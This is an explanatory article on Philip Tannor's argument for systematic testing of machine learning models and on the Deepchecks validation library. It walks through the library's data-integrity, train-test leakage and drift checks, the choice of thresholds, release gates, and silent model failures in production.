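# Philip Tannor's Case for Systematic Testing of Machine Learning Models

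## What does Philip Tannor say is missing from machine learning practice?

Philip Tannor is a data scientist who co-founded the Israeli company Deepchecks in 2019 and was its chief executive. His main public argument is that people who build machine learning models should test them as systematically as programmers test software, during research, at release and for as long as the model stays in use. In January 2022, Deepchecks released a free library for this kind of testing in the programming language Python.

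Tannor came to machine learning through the Israeli military. He graduated in the 2012 class of Talpiot, a selective technology programme, and holds a master's degree in electrical engineering from Tel Aviv University, according to his company biography, Deepchecks' *Philip Tannor*. He and his co-founder Shir Chorev, Deepchecks' chief technology officer, both served in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. Chorev told TechCrunch, in remarks reprinted by NoCamels, that both had led AI research and brought models into production before they started Deepchecks. In May 2026 the cybersecurity firm Check Point (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Deepchecks' team and intellectual property.

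### Models, accuracy scores and tests

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It takes 10,000 past loans and feeds 8,000 of them, the training data, to an algorithm that adjusts the model until its predictions fit what happened. The bank holds back the other 2,000 loans, the test data, and uses the finished model to predict their outcomes. If 1,800 predictions are right, the model's accuracy is 90 per cent.

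That figure is an average and can hide poor results for particular groups. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants in the test data are self-employed, and the model gets 60 of them wrong. Its accuracy is then 40 per cent for the self-employed and nearly 93 per cent for everyone else, but still 90 per cent overall. The overall figure also would not show that some loans were in both the training and test data, so that the model had already seen the answers, or that next year's applicants will differ from last year's.

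In a software test, by contrast, the programmer chooses an input, works out the correct output, then runs the code and checks that its output matches. A function that calculates simple monthly interest should return 10 for a balance of 1,000 at 12 per cent a year, and the test fails if it returns any other number. Such tests are easy to write because programmers know what the code should return, as Tania Allard, a developer advocate at Microsoft, explained in *Testing ML systems*, an episode of the Practical AI podcast that predates the Deepchecks library. Nobody can write out the right answer for every applicant a loan model will assess. Allard therefore recommends that teams test a wider set of things: whether each input variable has the distribution they expect, whether a second training run reproduces the first, whether the model has learned a bias from its data, and whether an extra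 variable is useful enough to justify the extra computation.

Yan, in *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*, credits a post by the engineer Jeremy Jordan for the distinction that software tests check written logic, while machine learning tests check learned logic. Both writers also distinguish evaluating a model, which means computing a metric such as accuracy on unseen data, from testing it, which means checking how it behaves. Deepchecks uses "validation" for the whole job of finding out whether data and a model are fit for use. In *Deepchecks*, the paper describing the library, Chorev, Tannor and colleagues (2022) include data integrity and mismatches between datasets in validation, as well as predictive performance.

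The work matters because a model's faults are seldom obvious. A conventional program that breaks tends to stop with an error message, whereas machine learning systems "fail silently", in the words of the textbook chapter MLSysBook's *ML Operations*. The bank's model would keep returning a yes or a no for each applicant, however bad its predictions had become. Engineers call their tools and practices for building, releasing and running models MLOps, after the DevOps practices of ordinary software teams. Tannor argues that MLOps has a gap.

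### The argument

Two short texts contain the argument in his own words. In the earlier one, Tannor (2022), in *900 Stars in 2 Weeks*, mostly tells the story of the library's launch, and he gives the state of machine learning practice a single paragraph. The later text is a statement of three sentences in the press release with which Deepchecks (2023) announced 14 million dollars of seed funding on 15 June 2023. Put together, they make an argument of this shape:

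1. It makes little sense to deploy software, and then monitor it, without first testing it thoroughly and systematically.
2. Yet this is how people treat machine learning applications today.
3. Practitioners who want tests typically write their own, which takes an enormous amount of work and needs senior staff.
4. Therefore validation should be part of every step in a model's life, and practitioners need common tools for it.

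Tannor worded his opening premise as a judgement about good sense. SiliconANGLE's *Deepchecks raises $14M to validate machine learning models continuously* (2023) turned it into a claim of fact, that software teams would never deploy code they had not systematically tested. Tannor's argument does not need this stronger claim, because a programmer who has shipped untested code can still agree that it was a poor idea.

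In 2022 Tannor described practitioners who test their models laboriously by hand, but in 2023 he described applications that go into use without proper testing. The two accounts are consistent if he means that models are tested, but not "thoroughly and systematically". A data scientist may write a dozen checks for one project, leave out others for lack of time, and start afresh on the next. Tannor does not say this explicitly, but on this reading his complaint is about the method and coverage of testing, rather than a claim that data scientists never check their models.

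Tannor mentions seniority only briefly, in a parenthesis: "requires seniors". Others said more about it at the 2023 launch. Yuval Rozio, a director at Alpha Wave Ventures, which led the funding round, said in the press release that companies often give quality assurance to people at the start of their careers, while in machine learning the job often falls to the most senior and best-paid person in the room. In VentureBeat's *Deepchecks raises funding and launches open source validation platform for ML models*, Chorev similarly contrasted the costly experts who validate models with the entry-level staff who often test software. If only an expert can decide what to check, each new model takes up more of that expert's time, and a tool with the common checks already written would save some of that time.

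Tannor cites no survey or measurement for any of this. He draws on conversations with customers and data scientists, and he had a product to promote. Evidence from outside the company does support his view that testing is important. Weights & Biases' *Shreya Shankar — Operationalizing Machine Learning* introduces a study, based on interviews with 18 machine learning engineers in a variety of industries, that identifies velocity, validation and versioning as the three marks of a successful deployment. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, illustrates the effort involved, describing how even a small change to a language model's standing instructions may take several days or weeks to make and test systematically. Neither source shows how many teams skip this work, the part of his argument that most needs numbers.

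### From monitoring to validation

Before turning to pre-release tests, Deepchecks spent about 18 months putting most of its development effort into monitoring software, which repeatedly measures a model's inputs, outputs and performance while the model is in use. Tannor gives commercial reasons for this. Heads of AI at large companies complained most about their models in production, and their employers would pay for help rather than insist on building the software themselves.

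Selling the product was slow. Before a customer could try it, someone inside the company had to get a provisional budget and the IT security department's consent. Tannor and Chorev wanted to build something that working data scientists would know by name, but this sales process gave them little contact with those people.

Around January 2021, the company's algorithm team piloted a website as a side project. A user would upload a model and its data, then download a PDF report on many aspects of both. The team showed it to four or five data scientists, who liked the idea but asked whether they could add their own checks, whether they had to send their data to somebody else's server, and whether they could have it as a Python package. The company concluded that the project needed a great deal of work and had too little in common with monitoring for one team to handle both, so it shelved the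 project.

Tannor kept bringing up the pilot when the company discussed its plans, because it could serve people a monitoring product could not, such as students and data scientists whose models were not yet in use. In September 2021, about eight months after the project stopped, the team found a way to use the same infrastructure to validate models before release and monitor them afterwards. The new design addressed nearly all of the data scientists' questions. It would be a Python package with checks that users could add, remove or adjust. It would also be open source, so that an organisation with sensitive data could run it on its own machines and outsiders could contribute checks.

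A three-day hackathon in October produced a working demonstration, and the company then moved more than 80 per cent of its resources to the library. To pass the company's test for launch, a majority of trial users had to say both that they would have used the package if they had found it without knowing the company and that they would recommend it to a friend. The library came out as planned on 6 January 2022.

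Tannor's essay, written within weeks of the launch, is a better guide to this history than later accounts, which shorten it. According to the essay, the change took well over a year and included a false start. The 2023 press release says the founders started with a "traditional" MLOps product and quickly realised that they needed open source at the core. SiliconANGLE says they soon realised that validating models was a larger opportunity than building them, but the essay shows that their first product monitored models that customers had already built.

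The longer version helps explain the argument. When Tannor objected in 2023 to people who monitor what they have never properly tested, he was describing his own company's first approach to the market, which put monitoring before testing. He moved to earlier testing partly because of a distribution problem. The company could sell monitoring only to organisations with models in production, while anyone with a dataset and a model can use a test. That history may explain the argument's tone, but it doesn't count against the argument. In both texts Tannor writes about labour, access and tools, and he doesn't describe a particular model that did harm because it wasn't tested.

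### A missing component, or a missing layer?

In his 2022 essay, Tannor argued that machine learning teams lacked a ready-made testing tool that anyone could inspect and start using. He called this "a significant missing component in the ML stack", where the stack is the set of tools that a team uses to build, release and run its models. He acknowledged that products for testing and validation had begun to appear, but their makers would show them only to people who got in touch. Machine learning practitioners, even at banks and drug companies, avoid buying that way when they can, so they wrote their own tests. Tannor also hoped for "a common language & standard protocol" for testing and validation.

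Tannor's wording was not new. In March 2021, the MLOps Community's *A Missing Link in the ML Infrastructure Stack* (2021) presented a talk by Josh Tobin, a former OpenAI researcher who was then starting a machine learning company. INFORMS's *The MLOps Stack is Missing a Layer* (2022), a closer parallel, appeared about nine months after Tannor's essay. It is a viewpoint article by Shameek Kundu and Shayak Sen for a professional society in operations research and analytics. Both men worked for TruEra, and the byline on the company's own copy, Kundu and Sen's *The MLOps Stack is Missing A Layer*, lists Kundu as head of financial services and chief strategy officer and Sen as co-founder and chief technology officer. They closed by reporting that products to fill the gap were increasingly in use, so they too were writing about a market in which they had an interest.

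Kundu and Sen agree with Tannor about the symptoms. They say data scientists build ad hoc tests and lose a lot of time working out why a model went wrong. Like Tannor, they draw a comparison with software, saying MLOps is where software engineering was a few decades ago, with very few tools for testing, debugging and meaningful monitoring. They also want quality checks throughout the life cycle.

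They differ on what is missing and why. Kundu and Sen sort existing tools by the stage they serve (data, training or after deployment) and by whether they do the computing or keep the records. They argue that nearly all of these tools deal with logistics, so an organisation can retrain and release models quickly and automatically with little idea whether the models are any good. The layer they say is missing would sit on top of the stack and manage model quality, which they define broadly to include transparency, conceptual soundness, stability, security, privacy and data quality. They attribute its absence to an immature understanding of quality, the uncertainty and constant iteration of machine learning work, and the fact that speed is easier to measure.

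Tannor's explanation concerns access, and his remedy is open source. He offers no comparable theory of quality. Kundu and Sen mention open-source projects only among the many existing tools, not as a remedy. The two views are compatible, since a team with many free checks could still lack an adequate idea of what makes its model good, as Kundu and Sen's view suggests, and a team with an excellent idea of quality could still test too little because each test takes a senior person an afternoon, as Tannor's suggests. Security Boulevard's *Check Point Acquires Deepchecks as It Builds Out Agentic Security Platform* (2026) has since applied the word "layer" to Deepchecks, describing the purchase as giving the buyer a "validation layer", which is the outlet's phrase and not Tannor's.

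Much of what the two companies were urging had been in print since 2017. Breck, Cai and colleagues, five engineers at Google, published *The ML Test Score* (2017), a rubric of 28 tests and monitoring needs drawn from their experience with a wide range of production systems. Its four groups of items cover features and data, model development, infrastructure, and monitoring. Teams use the rubric to score themselves. In the version that Allard explained on Practical AI, a step with no test earns no points, a manual test earns about one, and automated tests are a sign of a more mature team. Four months before Deepchecks released its library, Combessie (2021), in *How did the idea of Giskard emerge*, named the rubric as an inspiration for Giskard, another testing business.

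Breck and his co-authors also wrote that specific tests are hard to formulate for a model because it is hard to specify in advance how the model should behave, a difficulty Tannor doesn't discuss in either text. In the interest example above, the programmer could write down the one right answer before running anything. For a loan model, somebody must decide what would count as a failure, and a shortage of tools is only part of why that is hard.

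By 2022, informed practitioners already accepted that models need many kinds of tests, both before and after release. Tannor emphasized how much work it took to follow that advice. A team that adopted the Google rubric still had to write its tests, but Tannor said a data scientist using the Deepchecks library could print the results of a complete suite by adding three to eight lines of code to an existing notebook.

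## How can data and a model be tested before release?

Every test in the Deepchecks library starts with a check, which measures one aspect of the data or the model. A check returns a value, such as the percentage of duplicate rows, and usually a chart or table. The user can add a condition, a rule that turns the value into a pass, a warning or a fail. A suite is an ordered collection of checks, with or without conditions, that runs with a single command and produces a summary report. These definitions come from a 2022 paper by Chorev, Tannor and eight co-authors.

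The paper's example is a condition that fails when more than 5 per cent of the samples in the training data (single examples, such as one past loan) are duplicates. Some duplicates are legitimate. A data scientist may have copied rare cases on purpose so that they count for more in training, which is called oversampling. Or the data may contain so little about each case that different cases look the same, as when two borrowers of the same age and income ask for the same amount. But if nobody expected duplicates, the software that gathers the data may have loaded some records twice. The condition does not distinguish between these situations, so Chorev and colleagues treat a warning or a fail as a reason to investigate.

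The library needs little access to the model. For data in tables, it requires a function that returns the model's predictions and, if the model sorts cases into classes, another that returns its probabilities. The paper describes ready-made suites for three stages of a project: when new data arrive, after the data scientist splits them into training and test sets, and after training. The full suite in Deepchecks' *Full Suite Quickstart* combines all three suites, and 32 of its 35 checks have a default condition.

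### New data

The first suite needs only a table of data, so it can find faults before anyone has trained a model. Unwanted duplicates give some samples extra weight in training. If the test data contain the same duplicates, the test score is skewed in the same way and looks normal. Whether rows count as duplicates depends on which columns are compared. In a dataset of 11,350 web pages for training a phishing detector, Deepchecks' *Data Duplicates* check finds one repeated pair when it compares every column, but at least ten groups of repeated rows when it ignores the date of collection.

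A column has mixed types when it contains both text and numbers, which Deepchecks' *Mixed Data Types* describes as a possible sign of trouble in data collection. In Domino's *High-standard ML validation with Deepchecks* (2022), Noam Bressler, who co-wrote the library paper, takes a modified dataset of vehicle insurance claims through all three stages. The suite found one row with zeros for the day and month of the claim. It also led him to a column in which most months had names such as "Jan" but about 500 of some 11,500 rows had numbers. A model would treat "Jan" and "1" as unrelated categories and learn about January from two separate groups of claims. Test data from the same source would have the same mixture, so a good test score would not rule out the problem.

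According to Deepchecks' *Data Integrity Suite Quickstart*, a column passes the default condition for mixed types if the rarer type makes up less than 1 per cent or more than 10 per cent of it. One stray row in 11,500 would therefore pass, although Bressler's run gave a warning about such a row.

Labels conflict when identical samples have different recorded answers, for example when two loan applicants have the same details but only one repaid. Deepchecks' *Conflicting Labels* gives two possible causes, which are that somebody mislabelled a sample or that the data lack a feature (an input variable, such as income) that would separate the cases. A model that gives identical inputs the same answer cannot match both labels. The mismatch counts as a model error in the accuracy score, and even a high score may include answers that match a wrong label. The default condition allows no conflicts,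 which is strict for loans because two similar borrowers can have different luck.

Outliers are samples unlike the rest. The outlier check looks at all features together because ordinary values can form an odd combination. For example, an age of 19 and 30 years of employment are each plausible, but not in the same person. According to Deepchecks' *Outlier Sample Detection*, the method compares how crowded the data are around a sample and around its nearest neighbours. A model can learn from a few impossible records and still do well overall, because they barely change an average score. The check has no default condition, so the user must decide which outliers are errors.

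### After the split

The second suite compares the training data with the test data. The two should resemble each other, but no information about the test answers should reach the model during training.

The suite first checks whether each class is about as common in one set as in the other. If a split leaves very few defaults in the test data, a model that almost always predicts repayment will score highly there, even if it recognises defaults badly.

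Another check looks for samples that appear in both the training and test sets. These samples bias the test score, according to Deepchecks' *Train Test Samples Mix*. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of new loans right, and every loan it saw in training. If 5 per cent of the test loans are repeats, the most that the check's current default condition allows, the model's measured accuracy is 90.5 per cent. If 40 per cent are repeats, it is 94 per cent.

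Repeated samples are one form of data leakage. Another occurs when a feature contains information that will not be available at the time of prediction. Deepchecks' *Single Feature Contribution Train Test* describes a bank that predicts repayment from the number of late payments, which it learns only after making the loan. The feature is in both the training and test data, so the model does well on both, and comparing the two scores does not reveal the leak. The bank would discover it only when it tried to assess a new applicant.

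To catch this, the library calculates a predictive power score for each feature. It trains a small decision tree on that feature alone and compares the result with a naive guess. A score of 0 means the feature doesn't help predict the answer, and 1 means it predicts the answer perfectly. By default, the suite flags a feature that scores 0.7 or more in the training data, or whose training and test scores differ by 0.2 or more. A gap between the two scores can also reveal other faults. In an example from the same guide, a coffee chain trained a model on data from one state and tested it on data from all of them, and the time of day was much less useful in the test data. The chain had stored every time in Coordinated Universal Time, so the same recorded time corresponded to different local times in different states.

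A high predictive power score can suggest a problem but doesn't prove one. The full suite's tutorial uses a small, simple dataset of iris flowers, which fails the condition on predictive power, but Deepchecks notes that this doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong.

Some leakage leaves little trace in the finished data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) opens with an example of 200 samples, each with 10,000 random numbers as features and a random label. Nothing can predict such labels, so accuracy should be about 0.5. But the program picks the 25 features that best match the labels across all 200 samples before it splits the data, and the reported accuracy is 0.76. Among 10,000 random columns, some match the labels by luck, including the labels of samples that end up in the test data. A test suite that checks only the finished training and test tables has little chance of detecting that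 the steps were in the wrong order, because the tables share no rows and no single feature gives the answer away.

Testing can itself cause this kind of leakage. *Python Data Validation*, course material from UBC DSCI at the University of British Columbia, teaches students to run certain Deepchecks checks only on the training data. If students use the whole dataset to study how features relate to labels, and then choose features based on what they find, they repeat the mistake in the random-number example.

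### Measuring train-test drift

Train-test drift is a difference between the two sets in how often values occur. It matters because a score on one mix of cases may not hold for another. For features made up of categories, the 2022 paper uses the Population Stability Index. If p is a category's share of the training data and q its share of the test data, the index is the sum over all categories of

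(q − p) × ln(q / p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors have the same sign, so every category adds either zero or a positive amount, and the index is zero only when all the shares match. In this invented example, a company has three types of customer:

| Customer type | Training share (p) | Test share (q) | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
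| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.063. Types A and C both moved by ten percentage points, but C adds nearly twice as much because it started smaller. If a category is missing from one of the sets, the index can't be calculated, because the formula would require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Software has to replace the zero with a small number or merge the category with another.

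For numerical features, the paper uses the earth mover's distance, which is the area between the cumulative distribution curves of the training and test data. Each curve gives the share of samples at or below each value. Suppose half the training customers are 30 years old and half are 50, while half the test customers are 30 and half are 60. The curves differ only between 50 and 60, where the training curve is at 1 and the test curve is at 0.5. The area is 10 years × 0.5, or 5 years, which is also how much customers' ages would have to change on average to turn one dataset into the other. Because the distance is in years, a general threshold such as 0.1 makes sense only after rescaling.

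Deepchecks' *FeatureDrift* now defaults to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for numbers and Cramér's V for categories, and keeps the two older measures as options. NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* defines the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic as the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, so it always lies between 0 and 1. In the age example it is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the older test customers were 90 instead of 60, but the earth mover's distance would rise from 5 years to 20.

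Cramér's V, which comes from the chi-squared test, also runs from 0 to 1. Deepchecks' *Drift User Guide* recommends it over the Population Stability Index because the index has no upper limit, is hard to interpret and misses changes in small categories. For the invented customers, V is about 0.12 if the training and test sets are the same size.

The switch makes old thresholds unreliable. Deepchecks' *Train Test Feature Drift*, from the older documentation, and Deepchecks' *Feature Drift*, from the newer, score the same artificial data:

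| Feature | Older measure | Score | Newer measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, no drift added | Earth mover's distance | 0.020 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.055 |
| Number, drift added | Earth mover's distance | 0.343 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.699 |
| Category, no drift added | Population Stability Index | 0.004 | Cramér's V | 0.005 |
| Category, drift added | Population Stability Index | 0.223 | Cramér's V | 0.229 |

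Both tutorials set the drift limit at 0.1 for numerical features and 0.2 for categorical ones. Under the newer measure, the drift score of a numerical feature without added drift is already more than half the limit.

All four measures take one feature at a time, so they miss changes in how features combine. To detect these, the library mixes the two datasets and trains a classifier to tell which one each sample came from. If the classifier succeeds, the datasets differ. Deepchecks' *Train-Test Validation Suite Quickstart* applies this method to real loan records. The first split used June and July for training and August for testing. Because the records covered two years, some training loans were made after some of the test loans, and a check on dates caught this leak. Training on 2017 and testing on 2018 removed the leak but revealed drift, mainly in the combination of interest rate and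 loan grade. Given one loan from each year, the classifier would correctly tell which came from which year about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The data scientist must then either find a split with less drift or decide that the model will face the same change in use.

### Choosing a threshold

Whether an index of 0.063 is acceptable depends on the limit chosen for drift. The older Deepchecks tutorial sets a limit of 0.2. Evidently AI's *Data drift parameters*, the documentation of another testing tool, gives a default of 0.1 for the same index. The invented customer data passes under both limits. If types A and C each made up 35 per cent of the test data, the index would be about 0.14, which passes under the 0.2 limit but fails under the 0.1 limit.

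The right threshold depends on how the drift affects the model's accuracy, which the index does not measure. Suppose the model is right for 95 per cent of type A customers, 90 per cent of type B and 60 per cent of type C. The original change in the mix, with its index of 0.063, lowers overall accuracy from 86.5 to 83 per cent. If the model were equally accurate for all three types, the same change would not affect overall accuracy.

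Drift in small categories is especially hard to detect. When fraud doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of transactions, the index is only about 0.0014. Deepchecks gives this change as an example of drift that its default settings miss, although it may matter greatly to a business, and offers a setting that weights every class equally.

A data scientist can also satisfy a condition without solving the problem behind it. In the insurance example, the suite found car makes in the test data that were absent from the training data. Bressler deleted the Ferraris and Lexuses from the test data, and the condition passed, but an insurer that used the model would still receive claims for those cars. In the same run, the drift check exposed a mistake it was not designed to find by flagging the policy number, a running count that Bressler had accidentally left among the features.

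### After training

The third suite tests the model's predictions, first by comparing the model with a simple baseline that, by default, always guesses the most common class. On the phishing data in Deepchecks' *Simple Model Comparison*, this baseline would be right about 97 per cent of the time without identifying any member of the rarer class. The check therefore scores each class separately using the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The baseline scores 0.9843 on the common class and 0 on the rare one, compared with 0.9966 and 0.8840 for the trained model.

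The condition uses a quantity called gain:

(model score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

For the common class, the gain is about 0.78, meaning that the model's small lead closes more than three-quarters of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The default condition requires a gain above 10 per cent for every class. Bressler's first fraud model performed almost the same as a program that always answered "no fraud", because fraud was rare in the data.

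Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. According to Deepchecks' *Calibration Score*, samples given a 0.7 probability of belonging to a class should belong to it 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy does not measure this. Suppose 90 per cent of a group of loan applicants repay, and two models predict that every applicant will. One gives each applicant a 90 per cent chance of repaying and the other gives 99 per cent. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but a bank that relied on the second would expect one default in 100 loans and get ten. The check plots predicted probabilities against actual frequencies and calculates the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome. It has no built-in condition for passing or failing.

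A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not recur elsewhere. One check compares training and test scores and, by default, fails if the test score is at least 10 per cent lower. Deepchecks' *Boosting Overfit* describes another check for boosted models, which add small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The check scores the model with only its first few trees, then with progressively more, and fails if the final test score is over 5 per cent below the best score along the way. It can therefore detect overfitting even when the final score looks good, as when a model scores 0.90 with all its trees but 0.96 with fewer.

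If the data scientist uses this result to pick the number of trees that does best on the test data, those data have helped to build the model, and an unbiased score now needs a third dataset. Bressler's article and Deepchecks' *Model Evaluation Suite Quickstart* both retrain a model after looking at its test results and then measure it again on the same test data. The *Quickstart* model, which predicts wine quality, beat the baseline but overfitted, and it did poorly on wines with a lot of alcohol or little sulphur dioxide. The *Quickstart* then reduces the number of trees, raises the permitted drop in score from 10 to 30 per cent and removes the check for systematic error. After these changes the suite passes, with warnings ignored. The *Quickstart* says openly that the model needs more work, but a reader who saw only the final "True" on the screen would not know this.

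The search for weak segments is meant to find groups like the bank's self-employed applicants, where overall accuracy hid the model's poor results. Deepchecks' *Weak Segments Performance* describes a check that calculates the model's error on each sample, then trains small decision trees, on two features at a time, to predict where the errors are large. It then measures the model's performance in each group the trees identify. In an example with loan data, the worst group was loans with interest rates above about 16.3 per cent. These made up a third of the data, and the model was right on only 63 per cent of them.

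By default, a model fails if its score in the weakest segment is at most 80 per cent of its average score. The invented bank's model would easily fail if the check found the self-employed, but the check might miss them because it searches only the features that most influence the model's predictions. Some groups, especially small ones, will also look weak by chance.

Users can switch such conditions off by accident. In the full suite's tutorial, Deepchecks means to remove the conditions on predictive power that failed for the iris data. But the code selects a check by its position in the list, and the check at that position is for weak segments. Anyone who copied the tutorial would still see a chart of the model's weakest segments, but the suite would no longer fail the model because of them. Similarly, in the data integrity tutorial, Deepchecks means to allow several spellings of "organic"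 but turns off the condition for mixed types.

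## What should be tested at release and in production?

The checks in the Deepchecks library need little more than data and a model, so a team can keep running them after the model leaves the data scientist's computer. Tannor dates this idea to September 2021. In Tannor's account, customers of the company's monitoring system would set up dashboards and alert policies from the same suites that data scientists used before release. Breck and colleagues had listed tests and monitoring needs together, and Deepchecks proposed to run both with the same code.

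### One check, three uses

Deepchecks says it uses "the exact same checks" throughout a model's life, with different outputs at each stage. For example, a check that compares the mix of customer types in two datasets might have a condition that fails when the drift index is above 0.2.

During research, a data scientist runs the check on the training and test data in a notebook and decides what to do about any drift. She can export the result from Deepchecks as an HTML report.

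At release, the check runs without anyone looking at a chart. Many software teams use continuous integration (CI), in which a server runs tests whenever somebody changes the code, data or model. The server compares the new model's training data with the latest customer records, gets the result in a machine-readable format, and stops the release if the index is above 0.2.

In production, a scheduler runs the check every night on that day's customers. Deepchecks' monitoring system, designed to receive data over time, alerts the engineer on call if the index is above 0.2.

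Sharing checks in this way saves work. A data scientist who finds a new kind of fault during research can write one check for it, and the same check can run in the release gate and the monitoring system. Chorev told VentureBeat in 2023 that practitioners could reuse tests throughout the life cycle and for different tasks.

But a check may not work equally well at every stage. Checks on accuracy, calibration and weak segments need the correct answers, which are included in test data but may arrive much later in production. Thresholds can also stop working when the amount of data changes. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data on incomes. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. With a limit of 0.2, the Population Stability Index gave an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people,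 on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. The index sorted people into ten bins, so a batch of 50 had only about five people per bin, and chance alone made the shares uneven.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size. It detected up to 90 per cent of the days on which Singh had shifted people's ages, while a classifier trained to tell old data from new detected at most 46 per cent. Singh used one dataset and five random seeds, so 200 is not a general minimum. But a small lender that copied its threshold from a notebook with thousands of rows could get a false alarm every day.

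### The release gate

A failed condition in CI stops the release until somebody fixes the fault or overrides the rule. A default threshold that a data scientist could ignore during research therefore helps determine, in CI, which models customers get.

A gate can also compare the new model with the one already in use. Suppose the company has improved its customer model, which is now right for 95 per cent of type A customers, 90 per cent of type B and 70 per cent of type C. These types make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of customers, so the model's overall accuracy is 88.5 per cent. A retrained version is right for 97, 91 and 62 per cent, which gives an overall accuracy of 88.2 per cent. A gate that allows overall accuracy to drop by one percentage point would pass the retrained version despite its much worse predictions for type C customers, but a separate condition for each type would block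 it.

In SE Radio's *Jacob Visovatti and Conner Goodrum on Testing ML Models for Enterprise Products*, two engineers from the speech recognition company Deepgram describe customers who feed its transcripts into other programs, for example to look for product names. Even a better speech model can disrupt those programs if it changes the transcripts significantly, so Visovatti stresses the need to test the whole chain, including the customer's part of it.

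Tests on stored data cannot show how a model will behave in a live system. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions in the production environment but clinicians don't see them. The clinical team releases the model only if it performs well enough and is useful enough. The trial's length depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts, so a model that predicts a rare event needs a longer trial.

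Thoughtworks (2023), a software consultancy, reported that teams were increasingly adding automated checks to their delivery pipelines or running them against models in production. The abstract of Chorev's (2026) talk *Why People Started Testing Their Models and Data in CI/CD Pipelines* describes the same trend. Neither source gives the number of teams doing this.

### How a model fails silently

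A model that passes every test at release can still fail later without an error message. Suppose the team that runs the company's app renames the field "customer type" to "segment":

1. The program that prepares the model's inputs looks for the old name and finds nothing.
2. It fills the gap with the most common value, type A, as it does for any missing value.
3. The model receives a complete record and returns a prediction in the usual form.
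4. Customers of types B and C now get predictions meant for type A, but nothing crashes and response times stay normal.
5. Weeks later, the company learns what its customers actually did and finds that accuracy has fallen.

A change in the world can have the same effect even when the software has no bug. In The Machine Learning Podcast's *Shedding Light On Silent Model Failures With NannyML* (2022), Wojtek Kuberski, a co-founder of the rival tool-maker NannyML, recalls building a model that removed the background from photographs of industrial tools. After the client changed its cameras, the model's results became very poor. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that a widely used algorithm for predicting sepsis gave more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care.

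Chorev told VentureBeat in 2023 that "frequent silent failures" are one reason testing machine learning is different.

How long a failure stays hidden depends largely on when the correct answers, or labels, arrive. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, found that teams measure performance mainly by comparing predictions with labels. Kuberski said in 2022 that lenders often wait a year, and sometimes two, to find out whether a credit model's predictions were right. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of such delays in simulated data. The detector took 1,300 samples to detect a change in the correct answers when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they were 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they were 2,000 samples late.

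### Data faults, input drift and concept drift

The renamed field is a data fault, because the customers are the same but their records are wrong. Data integrity checks can detect such faults without labels if they run early enough. A check that counts missing values before the program fills them in would catch the renamed field on the first day, but a later check would find only a sudden rise in type A customers. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after release, uses missing inputs, late data and unavailable features as signs of this kind of fault.

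In input drift, the records are correct but the mix of cases has changed. What the model learned about each type of customer still holds, but it may now receive more of the cases it handles badly. Drift checks can detect the change in mix without labels.

In concept drift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes than before. For example, type A customers who used to stay might start leaving for a competitor. What the model learned about them would then be wrong, although their records look the same. A check on the inputs alone cannot detect this, so the company has to compare predictions with outcomes.

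The customer model shows how differently these changes can appear to a monitoring system:

| What happens | Mix of A, B and C (%) | Drift index | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50, 30, 20 | 0 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| More type C customers | 20, 30, 50 | 0.55 | 81% | 81% |
| More type A customers | 75, 20, 5 | 0.35 | 92.75% | 92.75% |
| Model becomes right for only 60% of type A | 50, 30, 20 | 0 | 88.5% | 71% |

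With a limit of 0.2, the drift check raises an alarm in the second and third rows. Accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points in the second row but rose in the third. The check raises no alarm in the last row, where accuracy fell the most.

The estimated accuracy is the average of each type's accuracy at release, weighted by its current share of customers. When labels are late, Kuberski recommends estimating performance instead of only measuring drift, and this is a simple version of that approach. The estimate correctly separates the harmful change in the mix from the helpful one. It is wrong in the last row because it assumes the model is still as accurate for each type as it was at release.

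Data faults can also make such estimates wrong. If a faulty program recorded many type A customers as type C, the index could again be 0.55 although the customers had not changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested this problem on a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, a larger share of users listened very little. In another, a failure in combining two tables set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. A method that assumes the population has changed estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01 in the first simulation but was off by 0.16 in the second, where assuming unchanged performance would have given an error of only 0.09. A change in the population may call for retraining, while a data fault calls for repairs to the software that supplies the data.

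### The dispute over drift alarms

Critics of drift alarms argue that they often go off when a model is working well and fail to go off when it is not. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Monitoring*, give the example of a web shop that predicts which customers will leave. The shop's own advertising attracts young people, which changes the ages in the data but not how customers behave. Then a competitor's advertising draws young customers away, so they visit the shop's pages less often and the model's predictions become wrong. Both events cause input drift, and without labels engineers cannot tell from a drift check which one is harmful. Engineers who get too many alarms about harmless drift may begin to ignore all alarms.

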